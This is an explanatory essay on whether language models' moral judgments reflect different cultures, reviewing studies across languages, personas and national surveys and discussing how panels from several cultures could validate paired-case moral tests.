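People who need to pay a bribe to get a permit may be slower to condemn someone who pays one. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (Powdthavee, 2026) tested whether models absorb such attitudes from the languages they learn. Six models rated moral dilemmas in nine languages, ranging from Danish, whose speakers mostly live with little corruption, to Bengali.

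The first study stated the institutional problem explicitly and collected 48,128 ratings. Larger institutional differences between countries were not significantly associated with larger differences in ratings between their languages. The second study added stories that only hinted at the problem. There, the correlation between institutional distance and moral distance was 0.158, and a correlation at least that strong would appear by chance about one time in five. Powdthavee found a clearer association only after leaving out Chinese, in an exploratory analysis done after seeing the results. The association is therefore a reasonable hypothesis for another study to test, but this study is poor evidence for it.

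The results for kinship are particularly relevant to paired tests. Among the stories that only hinted at institutional problems, two about favouring a relative over merit showed the smallest differences between languages, with standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.05 on a five-point scale across the nine languages. Human societies differ much more in the importance they give family ties than these figures would suggest. However, the study has no human ratings of these stories, and averaging over six models could hide differences that point in opposite directions.

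### Comparisons with national surveys

Surveys such as the World Values Survey have answers from people in many more countries, but most of their questions are about general attitudes. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, used 13 questions about whether acts such as cheating on taxes, divorce and political violence can ever be justified. They asked GPT-4o mini each question ten times in every language the interviewers had used, then compared its average answers with those of each country's population.

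The model's answers varied between languages, but they matched people best in English-speaking and Western European countries. WEIRD countries and the rest of the world were generally closer together in the model's answers than in the surveys. The pattern depended on the subject:

- The model condemned tax cheating, bribery and similar acts almost equally in every language.
- Its answers on abortion, divorce, homosexuality and related matters clustered around the range typical of WEIRD countries.
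- Its answers on political violence varied more between countries than people's answers did.

A single model can therefore fit the first pattern on one subject and the third on another.

Part of the compression comes from the design. Argentina, Colombia and Mexico all get the same score from the model because interviewers in all three used only Spanish, so language alone can't reproduce the differences between them. But shared languages can't explain why the scores of countries with different languages, such as Sweden and Indonesia, would move closer together. The study also covers only one small model from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

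Two other studies asked models about countries by name. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) compared the probabilities a model assigned to approving and disapproving versions of English statements such as "People in {country} believe {topic} is {judgment}". This measures a model's predictions of what people in a country think, which may differ from its own verdict.

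Correlations with the World Values Survey varied widely. Gemma 2 9B's scores correlated at 0.44, while those of the much larger Llama 3.3 70B correlated at only 0.04. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which the researchers asked for a direct rating, did considerably better than most of the older models. A high correlation can still be misleading, because a model could achieve one by rating divorce as more acceptable than tax fraud, as people do almost everywhere.

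*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) found that models' scores varied less across countries than the survey scores did. The study tested only five models with fewer than a billion parameters, including two versions of GPT-2, so the result is weak evidence about current systems. Both studies also counted missing survey answers as 0 on a scale that starts at 1. If a tenth of the people surveyed in a country don't answer and the rest average 5, this lowers the country's average to 4.5 and makes it look stricter than it is.

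### Language, location and persona

Researchers can point a model towards a culture by changing the language of the prompt, by saying where the user lives, or by assigning the model a persona, but these methods aren't equivalent. A prompt in Spanish doesn't show whether the user lives in Madrid or Chicago. "I am from India" gives the model a fact about the user, while a persona such as "Answer as if you are from India" asks the model to think like an Indian.

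Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared all three, along with a request to predict how someone from the country would answer. They gave four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey, covering 13 combinations of language and country. For each prompt, they calculated

alignment = distance(English answer, survey) − distance(new answer, survey)

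The English answer is the one a model gives when the prompt mentions no country. If that answer is 0.40 away from the survey and the new answer is 0.30 away, the alignment is 0.10. A negative number means the new prompt moved the model's answers further from those of the people it was supposed to resemble.

| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
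| Local language only | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| User's country | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| Persona from the country | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| Prediction about the country | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Changing only the language shifted the models' answers by 0.11 to 0.14 on average, but left three of the four models' answers slightly further from those of the language's speakers, which is the third pattern again. Naming the country usually helped, and asking for a prediction helped most, except with Claude. The improvements were modest. GPT-5.4 started 0.343 away from the survey answers, and its predictions closed about a fifth of that distance.

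The distance could not have fallen to zero, because each model gave only one answer to each question under each prompt. If 60% of a country says yes and 40% says no, a model that says yes is still 0.40 away. Some of the remaining distance therefore reflects disagreement within countries. With only one answer per question and prompt, some of the shifts may also be random.

The models did best on subjects where countries differ in well-known ways. GPT-5.4's predictions had an alignment of 0.187 for religion and science, but 0.076 for morality and worldview. They improved very little for Britain, Canada and the United States. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that models recover the broad outline of a country more easily than the details, so a persona may produce something close to a national stereotype.

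*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) separated the effect of language from that of location in requests for personal advice, for example about an arranged marriage. When the user had named a country, switching from English to the local language made Claude Sonnet 4.5's advice about 0.14 points more group-oriented on a five-point scale, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's advice more individualist by about the same amount. GPT-5.4's advice also became more individualist, by 0.09 points, but that shift could be due to chance. These effects are small and come from only ten dilemmas, but since language moved two models in opposite directions, it is unlikely to be a reliable way to elicit a society's values.

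Some studies change the language and the persona together. To make models reason in Chinese, Li and colleagues used instructions such as telling the model that it was a native Chinese speaker, which also assigns it a persona. Telling models to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards reduced the effects without eliminating them, so the persona may account for part of the change.

Giving a model a national persona doesn't always change its answers much. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) describes prompting a model with "You are a Chinese national" or "You are an American national" before asking it to judge various acts. Powdthavee cites work by Haslett and colleagues, who found that leading models, including Chinese ones, resembled Western populations more than Chinese ones when answering in Mandarin, and that adding a Chinese persona made little difference.

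A paired test can accidentally include a cue about location. If a test-maker changes a character's name from Emma to Priya and the model gives more weight to family duty, the model may be predicting what people around Priya would accept. The change in verdict could then be a defensible reading of the situation or a stereotype about people with Indian names. Stating both characters' home town and family expectations would help distinguish the two, but it wouldn't settle whether models should adapt their verdicts to a place at all.

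### A narrower range of values

A model might also fail to reflect human disagreement because it uses too few kinds of reasons. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) compared models with people on 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. They kept every commenter's judgment, about 32 per dilemma, and asked each model for the same number of judgments. They then compared the share of people who judged the behaviour acceptable with the share of the model's answers that called it acceptable.

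The best individual models were off by about 25 percentage points on average. They did well where nearly everyone agreed, but the error for GPT models rose to about 34 points where people were almost evenly split, because the models often gave the same verdict nearly every time.

Russo and colleagues also classified the values in the explanations. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the models' mentions but only 35.2% of people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. A single model would probably have a narrower range of values than 32 strangers. The models also seem to share many of the same tendencies, since combining answers from all of them only reduced the average error in their verdicts from 25 points to 22.

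The people in this comparison all used one English-language forum, so it can't show which societies' values the models leave out. But the comparison does make it less likely that the models' usual answers cover the range of views worldwide. When the researchers gave models sets of values that people had used when discussing similar topics, the models' match with human judgments improved by 64.3%, while the diversity of the values they expressed rose by only 13.1%.

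## Whose relevance judgments should validate a global test

Language models can't settle which details of a moral case are irrelevant, since their verdicts don't reliably match any population's judgments. If a developer consults nobody, its own staff decide. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* complains that a team in San Francisco determined Claude's values, although people in dozens of countries use Claude.

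Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities published *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* in *Nature* in February 2026. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the university where co-author Joshua May teaches, they want tests to vary many details of a case, some morally relevant and some not. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. They also acknowledge a "problem of pluralism", because morality varies between cultures, and suggest that developing culturally specific tests may require a global initiative.

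Somebody would still have to decide which details are irrelevant in each culture. Even the relevance of a date can be disputed. Many Muslims consider lying during the fast of Ramadan especially serious, so moving a lie from one month to another could change their verdict.

A test-maker could ask people who live where the model is used, or a worldwide sample, which features are morally relevant. They could also test only features that people in every culture consider irrelevant, set minimum rights that no majority can override, or judge the model's reasons instead of how many people agree with it.

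### The people where the model is used

Local people know what a detail means in their society, and they live with the consequences of the advice. People in Bhubaneswar, for example, could have told an American test-maker that it matters whether a widow eats fish. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) argues that people who live under principles they have endorsed largely avoid having other people's values imposed on them. Americans already hold software to local principles when they criticise parole algorithms for departing from the ideas of fairness behind their criminal justice system.

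However, it isn't always clear who counts as local. If a Nigerian nurse in Leeds asks whether she must keep sending money to her brother, a British panel and a Nigerian panel both have some claim to judge the case. Gabriel also points out that advanced AI may be a global technology that is hard to divide by country.

A more serious problem is that local majorities may endorse discrimination by caste or sex. Suppose most panel members in a town say that a thief's caste should affect how severely people judge him. A test-maker who follows them will drop every paired case that could reveal caste bias. The test-maker might even require the verdict to change with caste and mark down a model that treats two thieves alike. Gabriel rejects the idea that whoever governs a territory may decide how AI is used there, and thinks developers may need to build in limits on oppressive practices even where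 most people support those practices.

### A sample of the whole world

A world panel would give everyone one vote, so no single country would set the standard. Gabriel notes that voting can express people's equality and make a decision legitimate, because voters have actually endorsed it.

AI developers have tried some public consultation. In 2023, Anthropic asked about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people living in 19 countries ranked possible replies to sensitive questions. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The participants agreed with an AI model's interpretation of the Spec about 80% of the time. OpenAI adopted some of the changes their answers suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or as impractical,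 so the public had an advisory role.

About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and everyone had to be able to read English. A global validation panel would face the same difficulties in recruiting people and combining their answers, even though this exercise didn't cover which details of a moral case are irrelevant.

Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, published the criteria for a good reply that these participants rated or wrote. The full version keeps criteria that conflict, while a shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each question. They warn that the shorter version "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives in our participant pool". For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full version includes a request to explain the Islamic context and another to leave out religious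 commentary unless the user asks for it, but the shorter version includes neither.

On average, about 17 people rated or wrote criteria for each question. If OpenAI assigned questions at random, around six of the 17 would have been living in the United States, leaving 11 for the other 18 countries. That is far too few to tell whether Kenyans and Japanese people disagreed about a particular reply. Sampling in proportion to population would reduce the American share, but small countries would have almost no influence.

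Combining votes can also produce an incoherent view. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) cites work by Christian List and Philip Pettit on this problem. The table illustrates it with three invented panel members judging the man who missed a shift to drive someone to an interview.

| | A friend has a stronger claim on his help than a neighbour | A claim that strong can excuse a missed shift | So it matters who the passenger is |
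|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chen | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons and rejects the conclusion. If the test-maker records only the last column, the passenger's identity will count as irrelevant. A model will then lose marks for drawing the conclusion that follows from two claims the majority accepts.

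Even a perfectly representative world panel would only report what people think, and popularity doesn't make a feature normatively relevant or irrelevant. Voting helps find the truth when voters make independent mistakes, but people who grew up with the same prejudice tend to make the same mistakes. Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* that crowdsourcing gives a model's answers neither enough justification nor enough political legitimacy on questions where reasonable people disagree.

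Asking people is still worthwhile, because they may know reasons the test-maker has missed. A panel's disagreement is a good reason to look again at a paired case, even if it doesn't settle whether the feature matters.

### Only what every culture calls irrelevant

A cautious test-maker could vary only the features that people in every sampled culture consider irrelevant. The political philosopher John Rawls described an "overlapping consensus", in which people accept the same principle for different religious or philosophical reasons. A Buddhist and a utilitarian can likewise agree that a shirt's colour has no bearing on theft without agreeing about why theft is wrong. If a model's verdict changes with the shirt's colour, a test that counts this as an error would be hard to fault for ignoring anyone's view.

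The agreement has to be about specific cases, because general words can hide disagreement. Nearly everyone would agree that "irrelevant personal details" shouldn't affect a verdict, but they could still disagree about which details are irrelevant. Gabriel discusses an analysis of 84 documents on AI ethics that found broad support for principles such as justice and fairness, but substantial disagreement about what they meant and how to apply them.

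Requiring every culture to agree leaves fewer features to test, and some will drop out by chance. Suppose 90% of people in every culture call a feature irrelevant, and the test-maker requires at least eight of ten raters in each culture to say so. The feature will pass in any one culture 93% of the time. The chance that it passes in every culture is 86% with two cultures, 48% with ten and 23% with twenty. Larger panels would prevent most of these chance failures. With 50 raters per culture and 40 required to agree, the feature would pass in all ten cultures about 91% of the time.

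Larger panels can't restore features on which cultures really disagree. Kinship, rank, religion and purity are likely to disappear from many cases as more cultures join. The test would then mostly vary clothes, weather and wording. It could still catch a lot of unstable behaviour, but it would reveal little about how a model treats families or people of low status. A single culture could also veto a pair about caste, so the rule would keep the verdicts that most need checking out of the test.

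### A floor that no majority can override

The test-maker could instead decide in advance that certain reasons never justify a difference in verdict. One such rule would be that nobody's interests count for less because of their sex or the caste they were born into. A panel could vote on whether friendship or religion is relevant, but it could not overturn that rule.

Human rights are the obvious source for such a floor. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights grants its rights without distinction of sex or birth, and Gabriel cites justifications for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. He also uses Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. Someone who might turn out to be a low-caste woman has a strong reason to reject a rule that treats high-caste men more leniently.

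But people who believe in caste may not agree to reason from behind the veil of ignorance. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026) notes that critics have accused the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of privileging Western liberal values. A floor therefore rests on a moral commitment to equality, and its supporters should defend it as one. The commitment isn't only Western, though. India's constitution has prohibited caste discrimination since 1950, and B. R. Ambedkar, who led its drafting, was born into a caste that others treated as untouchable.

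The floor also leaves most everyday cases open. Human rights mainly concern what states owe individuals, and they don't settle whether a man should miss work for a friend. Gabriel describes a trade-off between rights against interference, which have wide support but limited scope, and rights to goods and services, which would give more guidance but have less support. A floor with few rights will therefore be easier to defend than one with many.

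A global test should rule out particular kinds of reasons rather than whole features. Caste does not excuse theft, but it may matter when a university awards a scholarship meant for people from castes long excluded from education. People can reasonably disagree about that policy. A test-maker who labelled caste irrelevant everywhere would wrongly treat the scholarship as the same kind of discrimination as using caste to excuse theft.

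### Reasons instead of agreement

Snoswell and colleagues favor moving away from testing whether models match people's verdicts. They surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models, and found that 52 compared models' judgments with a reference answer, such as crowd workers' votes or experts' opinions. Only 10 assessed whether a verdict was reasonable, meaning within acceptable moral limits, whether or not it matched a particular answer. Nearly all the theories behind the tests came from Western philosophy and psychology.

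Unrepresentative crowd workers are only part of their complaint. On most moral problems above a certain level of complexity, they argue, reasonable people can disagree, so there is no single correct answer for a better sample to find. They propose four marks of a reasonable agent:

- its verdicts fall within an acceptable range
- it can justify them with adequate reasons
- it is consistent across morally similar situations
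- its mistakes are reasonable ones

A community could then steer a model towards its own view within those limits. One model could put friendship first and another could put work first, provided each could give good reasons.

The proposal still requires judgments of relevance. As Westen's objection to "treat like cases alike" implies, somebody has to decide which situations are "morally similar". Somebody also has to decide what counts as an acceptable range or an adequate reason. If the assessors all come from one philosophy department, their culture may affect those decisions as much as it would have affected their votes.

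Still, a reason is easier to assess fairly than a bare "no". An assessor from a country where friends come second to work can recognise an argument for missing the shift as serious without sharing the other person's priorities, though this takes some effort and goodwill.

Models may also give good reasons for a verdict that are unrelated to how they reached it. Libert and colleagues describe what Haas and colleagues call the "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates the form of moral reasoning without having stable moral commitments. None of the 69 papers checked whether the models' stated reasons had produced their verdicts.

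### Dissenters within a culture

Asking each culture separately still leaves the question of who speaks for it. Suppose a religious minority makes up a sixth of a country's population, and everyone in it thinks a feature matters while everyone else thinks it doesn't. A random panel of ten will include no one from the minority 16% of the time. Under the rule that eight must agree a feature is irrelevant, it takes three objections to block that label, and the panel will include three or more members of the minority only 22% of the time. Otherwise, the feature would be labeled irrelevant for the whole culture.

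The problem is worse when a custom harms the people who disagree with it. For example, a panel that recorded only the Druze women's advice to give way would miss that most of them thought the men's demands were unfair. Test-makers should recruit people harmed by a custom and let them answer in private.

Test designers can also collect the reasons behind people's judgments. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) had annotators record both their judgments and the moral grounds for them, and used the majority label as a practical point of comparison without treating it as moral truth. It also told annotators to assume ordinary circumstances unless the case said otherwise. This rule is sensible for one population, but people from different societies may assume different ordinary circumstances, so members of an international panel should also state what they assumed.

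If the purpose is to find reasons, a large panel is useful even when one side easily wins the vote. When 10% of a population sees a reason that others have missed, a random panel of ten will include at least one of those people 65% of the time, and a panel of 30 will 96% of the time. One good explanation could be enough to stop the test-maker from scoring a flip as an error. But people can offer a reason for almost anything, so the test-maker needs a way to tell which reasons are good enough.

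### Criteria for a defensible difference

A difference in verdict could count as defensible if it meets five conditions:

1. Someone can explain why the feature matters in this case, beyond saying that people have always judged that way.
2. The explanation doesn't depend on a factual claim that the evidence contradicts.
3. The people who give the reason also accept it in similar cases, including cases where it counts against them.
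4. The reason doesn't assume that anyone's interests count for less because of their birth or sex.
5. The reason is strong enough to justify the change in verdict, considering who bears the cost.

The second condition doesn't settle claims that nobody can test, such as whether a widow's meal offends her dead husband. A cautious test-maker could leave those pairs out of the error count unless they also violate the fourth condition.

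The man who excuses himself from work to help his oldest friend meets the conditions fairly well. Friends rely on each other, and he has helped build that reliance over many years, so his friend has a claim on him that a neighbour he barely knows does not. These facts are plausible. He meets the third condition if he would accept a colleague missing a shift for the same reason, even when he has to do the extra work. Nobody ranks below anyone else by birth, since the neighbour has his own friends who owe him the same loyalty.

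The fifth condition depends on the job. Friendship could reasonably change the verdict on a shop assistant who misses a quiet afternoon shift. It shouldn't change the verdict on a surgeon who misses an emergency operation to get a friend to an interview, because the patient may die and almost any other way of helping the friend would be better. A test-maker therefore can't approve "friendship" once and use it in every scenario.

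Jin and colleagues argue that developers should avoid perpetuating preferences that people consider harmful, partial or parochial. Favouring a friend is partial but not necessarily unfair. Most people would think less of a man who gave his oldest friend no more consideration than he gave a stranger.

Suppose a school dismisses a cook after parents refuse to let their children eat her food. In one version she comes from a high caste and the parents dislike her cooking. In the other the food is the same, but she comes from a low caste and the parents say her touch pollutes it. This pair changes both her caste and the parents' reason, so it can't isolate the effect of caste. A better pair would have the parents dislike the cooking in both versions and change only her caste. If a model rated the dismissal unfair to the high-caste cook but acceptable for the low-caste one, someone would have to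 justify treating the two cooks differently.

A defender might say that low-caste people are impure, or that the school has to keep the peace. If impurity means that the food will make children ill, the evidence contradicts the claim, and if it means spiritual harm, nobody can test it. The argument about peace has some merit, but the parents created the threat to peace, and the cook loses her job because of it.

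Asking people to imagine themselves in the cook's place doesn't always expose the problem. A sincere believer in caste could say that if he had been born into a low caste, he too should lose the job. He would be consistent and so meet the third condition, but his reason fails the fourth because it gives the cook's interest in her work less weight because of her birth. He can reject the fourth condition, and consistency alone won't prove him wrong. Still, he can't justify the dismissal to the cook without first asking her to accept that she matters less, which is a good reason not to let his vote decide the matter.

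The two cases would therefore go into different parts of a test. When the stakes are modest, a model that changes its verdict because someone is a friend should not be marked wrong. A model that changes its verdict because of the cook's caste should be, even if a local panel considers her caste relevant.

### Pooled and separate panels

For features that the floor leaves open, a test-maker still has to combine judgments from different places. Suppose 90% of people in Country A call a feature irrelevant, compared with 50% in Country B. One option is to recruit five people from each country and admit the feature if at least eight of the ten call it irrelevant. Using the binomial formula from the earlier calculation, this can happen in three ways:

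- all five from A agree, and so do at least three from B: 0.590 × 0.500 = 0.295
- four from A agree, and so do at least four from B: 0.328 × 0.188 = 0.062
- three from A agree, and so do all five from B: 0.073 × 0.031 = 0.002

The total is 0.359, so the panel will admit the disputed feature about 36% of the time. This is much better than the 93% for ten people from Country A, but still high for a feature that divides Country B evenly.

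The other option is to require agreement within each country. With ten raters from each country, and at least eight required to agree in both, the chance of passing is 0.930 × 0.055, or about 5%. Part of that improvement comes from using twice as many raters, so the table also compares panels of equal size.

| Rule | Raters | Admits the feature if 90% in A and 50% in B call it irrelevant | Admits the feature if 90% in both do |
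|---|---|---|---|
| Five from each, 8 of 10 overall | 10 | 36% | 93% |
| Five from each, 4 of 5 in both | 10 | 17% | 84% |
| Ten from each, 16 of 20 overall | 20 | 21% | 96% |
| Ten from each, 8 of 10 in both | 20 | 5% | 86% |

With 20 raters, separate panels cut the chance of admitting the disputed feature from 21% to 5%. They also reject more features that both countries mostly agree about. Separate panels are usually still the better choice, because a test-maker can write another pair to replace a good one that was rejected, but a disputed pair in the final test will penalise some models for a view that half of Country B shares.

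In the earlier example of 100 paired cases, a model that treated every disputed feature as relevant got an inconsistency score of 19% under Country A's panel. Its score would be about 8% under the pooled panel of ten and about 1% under the two separate panels of ten.

A larger pooled panel helps only if its membership is balanced. When each country supplies half of the raters, overall agreement is 70%, so a large panel that requires 80% will almost always reject the feature. If 85% of the raters come from Country A, agreement rises to 84%, and a large panel will almost always accept the feature. Adding more raters in the same proportions makes this mistaken acceptance more certain.

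The results from separate panels depend on how the test-maker divides the population. If Country B contains two equally populous regions, one where 80% call the feature irrelevant and another where 20% do, a national panel will show an even split and hide the regional difference. But a separate panel for every region, religion and class would soon become unmanageable, so it makes sense to begin with groups that are likely to disagree about the feature, according to earlier research or local informants.

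### Results by culture

When panelists disagree about a pair, test-makers can keep the pair in a separate part of the test and report how the model answers, without counting every flip as a mistake.

Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Jury Duty*, used this approach for AI models that rate images of food, clothes and buildings. Five American and five Chinese raters judged 626 images on a five-point scale. Raters within each panel agreed well, but the two panels' average ratings had a correlation of −0.12 and differed by 1.77 points on average. The panels agreed on a clearly high or clearly low rating for 266 images, and the researchers called the other 360 contested. They had chosen images likely to divide Americans and Chinese people, so that share doesn't show how often the two groups disagree in general. Some of the 360 may be images that both panels rated near the middle.

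On the images of Chinese subjects, the six models' ratings differed from the American panel's by an average of 1.83 points and from the Chinese panel's by 0.94. A comparison with the combined average would have hidden this difference, so Lee and colleagues recommend reporting agreement with each panel separately.

The models' ratings were close to the Chinese panel's partly because the models rarely gave low ratings and the Chinese raters were more generous on many of the contested images. A moral test could have the same problem. A model that rarely condemns anyone will seem to share the values of the most lenient culture, even if it ignores the features that make people there lenient.

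A report on a moral test might look like this, with invented figures for one model:

| Part of the test | Pairs | Verdict flips | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every panel calls the feature irrelevant | 60 | 3 | Count as errors |
| A difference would breach the floor | 15 | 1 | Count as errors, whatever the panels say |
| Panels disagree | 25 | 14 | Report by culture and examine the reasons |

A single score would show only that the model changed its verdict in 18% of pairs. The breakdown shows 4 errors in 75 pairs, or about 5%, and 14 flips that need closer study. Some of those flips may be random, so the test-maker should still repeat the runs. For the others, the test-maker could report how often the model sided with each country's majority.

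Tests that require a verdict to change can use the same method in reverse. An unchanged verdict should count as an error only if every panel says the feature must change the verdict, or if ignoring the feature would breach the floor.

Panels in several cultures need many more judgments. A test with 1,000 pairs, ten cultures and ten raters per culture needs 100,000 judgments. Lee and colleagues paid their raters $20 an hour. At that rate, if each judgment took a minute, the test would cost about $33,000, or $167,000 with 50 raters per culture. Recruitment, translation and checks that the questions mean the same thing in every culture would add to the cost. Large AI companies could easily afford this, but many university researchers could not.

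Test-makers can collect fewer ratings by stopping early. If eight of ten raters must call a feature irrelevant, the pair fails as soon as three say it matters. If the population is evenly divided over the feature, this takes about six ratings on average.

Recruiting suitable panelists may be harder than paying them. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* reports that most of the teams the company funded had serious difficulty recruiting people with poor internet access, and that some found people recruited online more optimistic about AI. Ten panels that include people without degrees or reliable internet access would probably be more useful than thirty panels of graduates recruited through the same websites.
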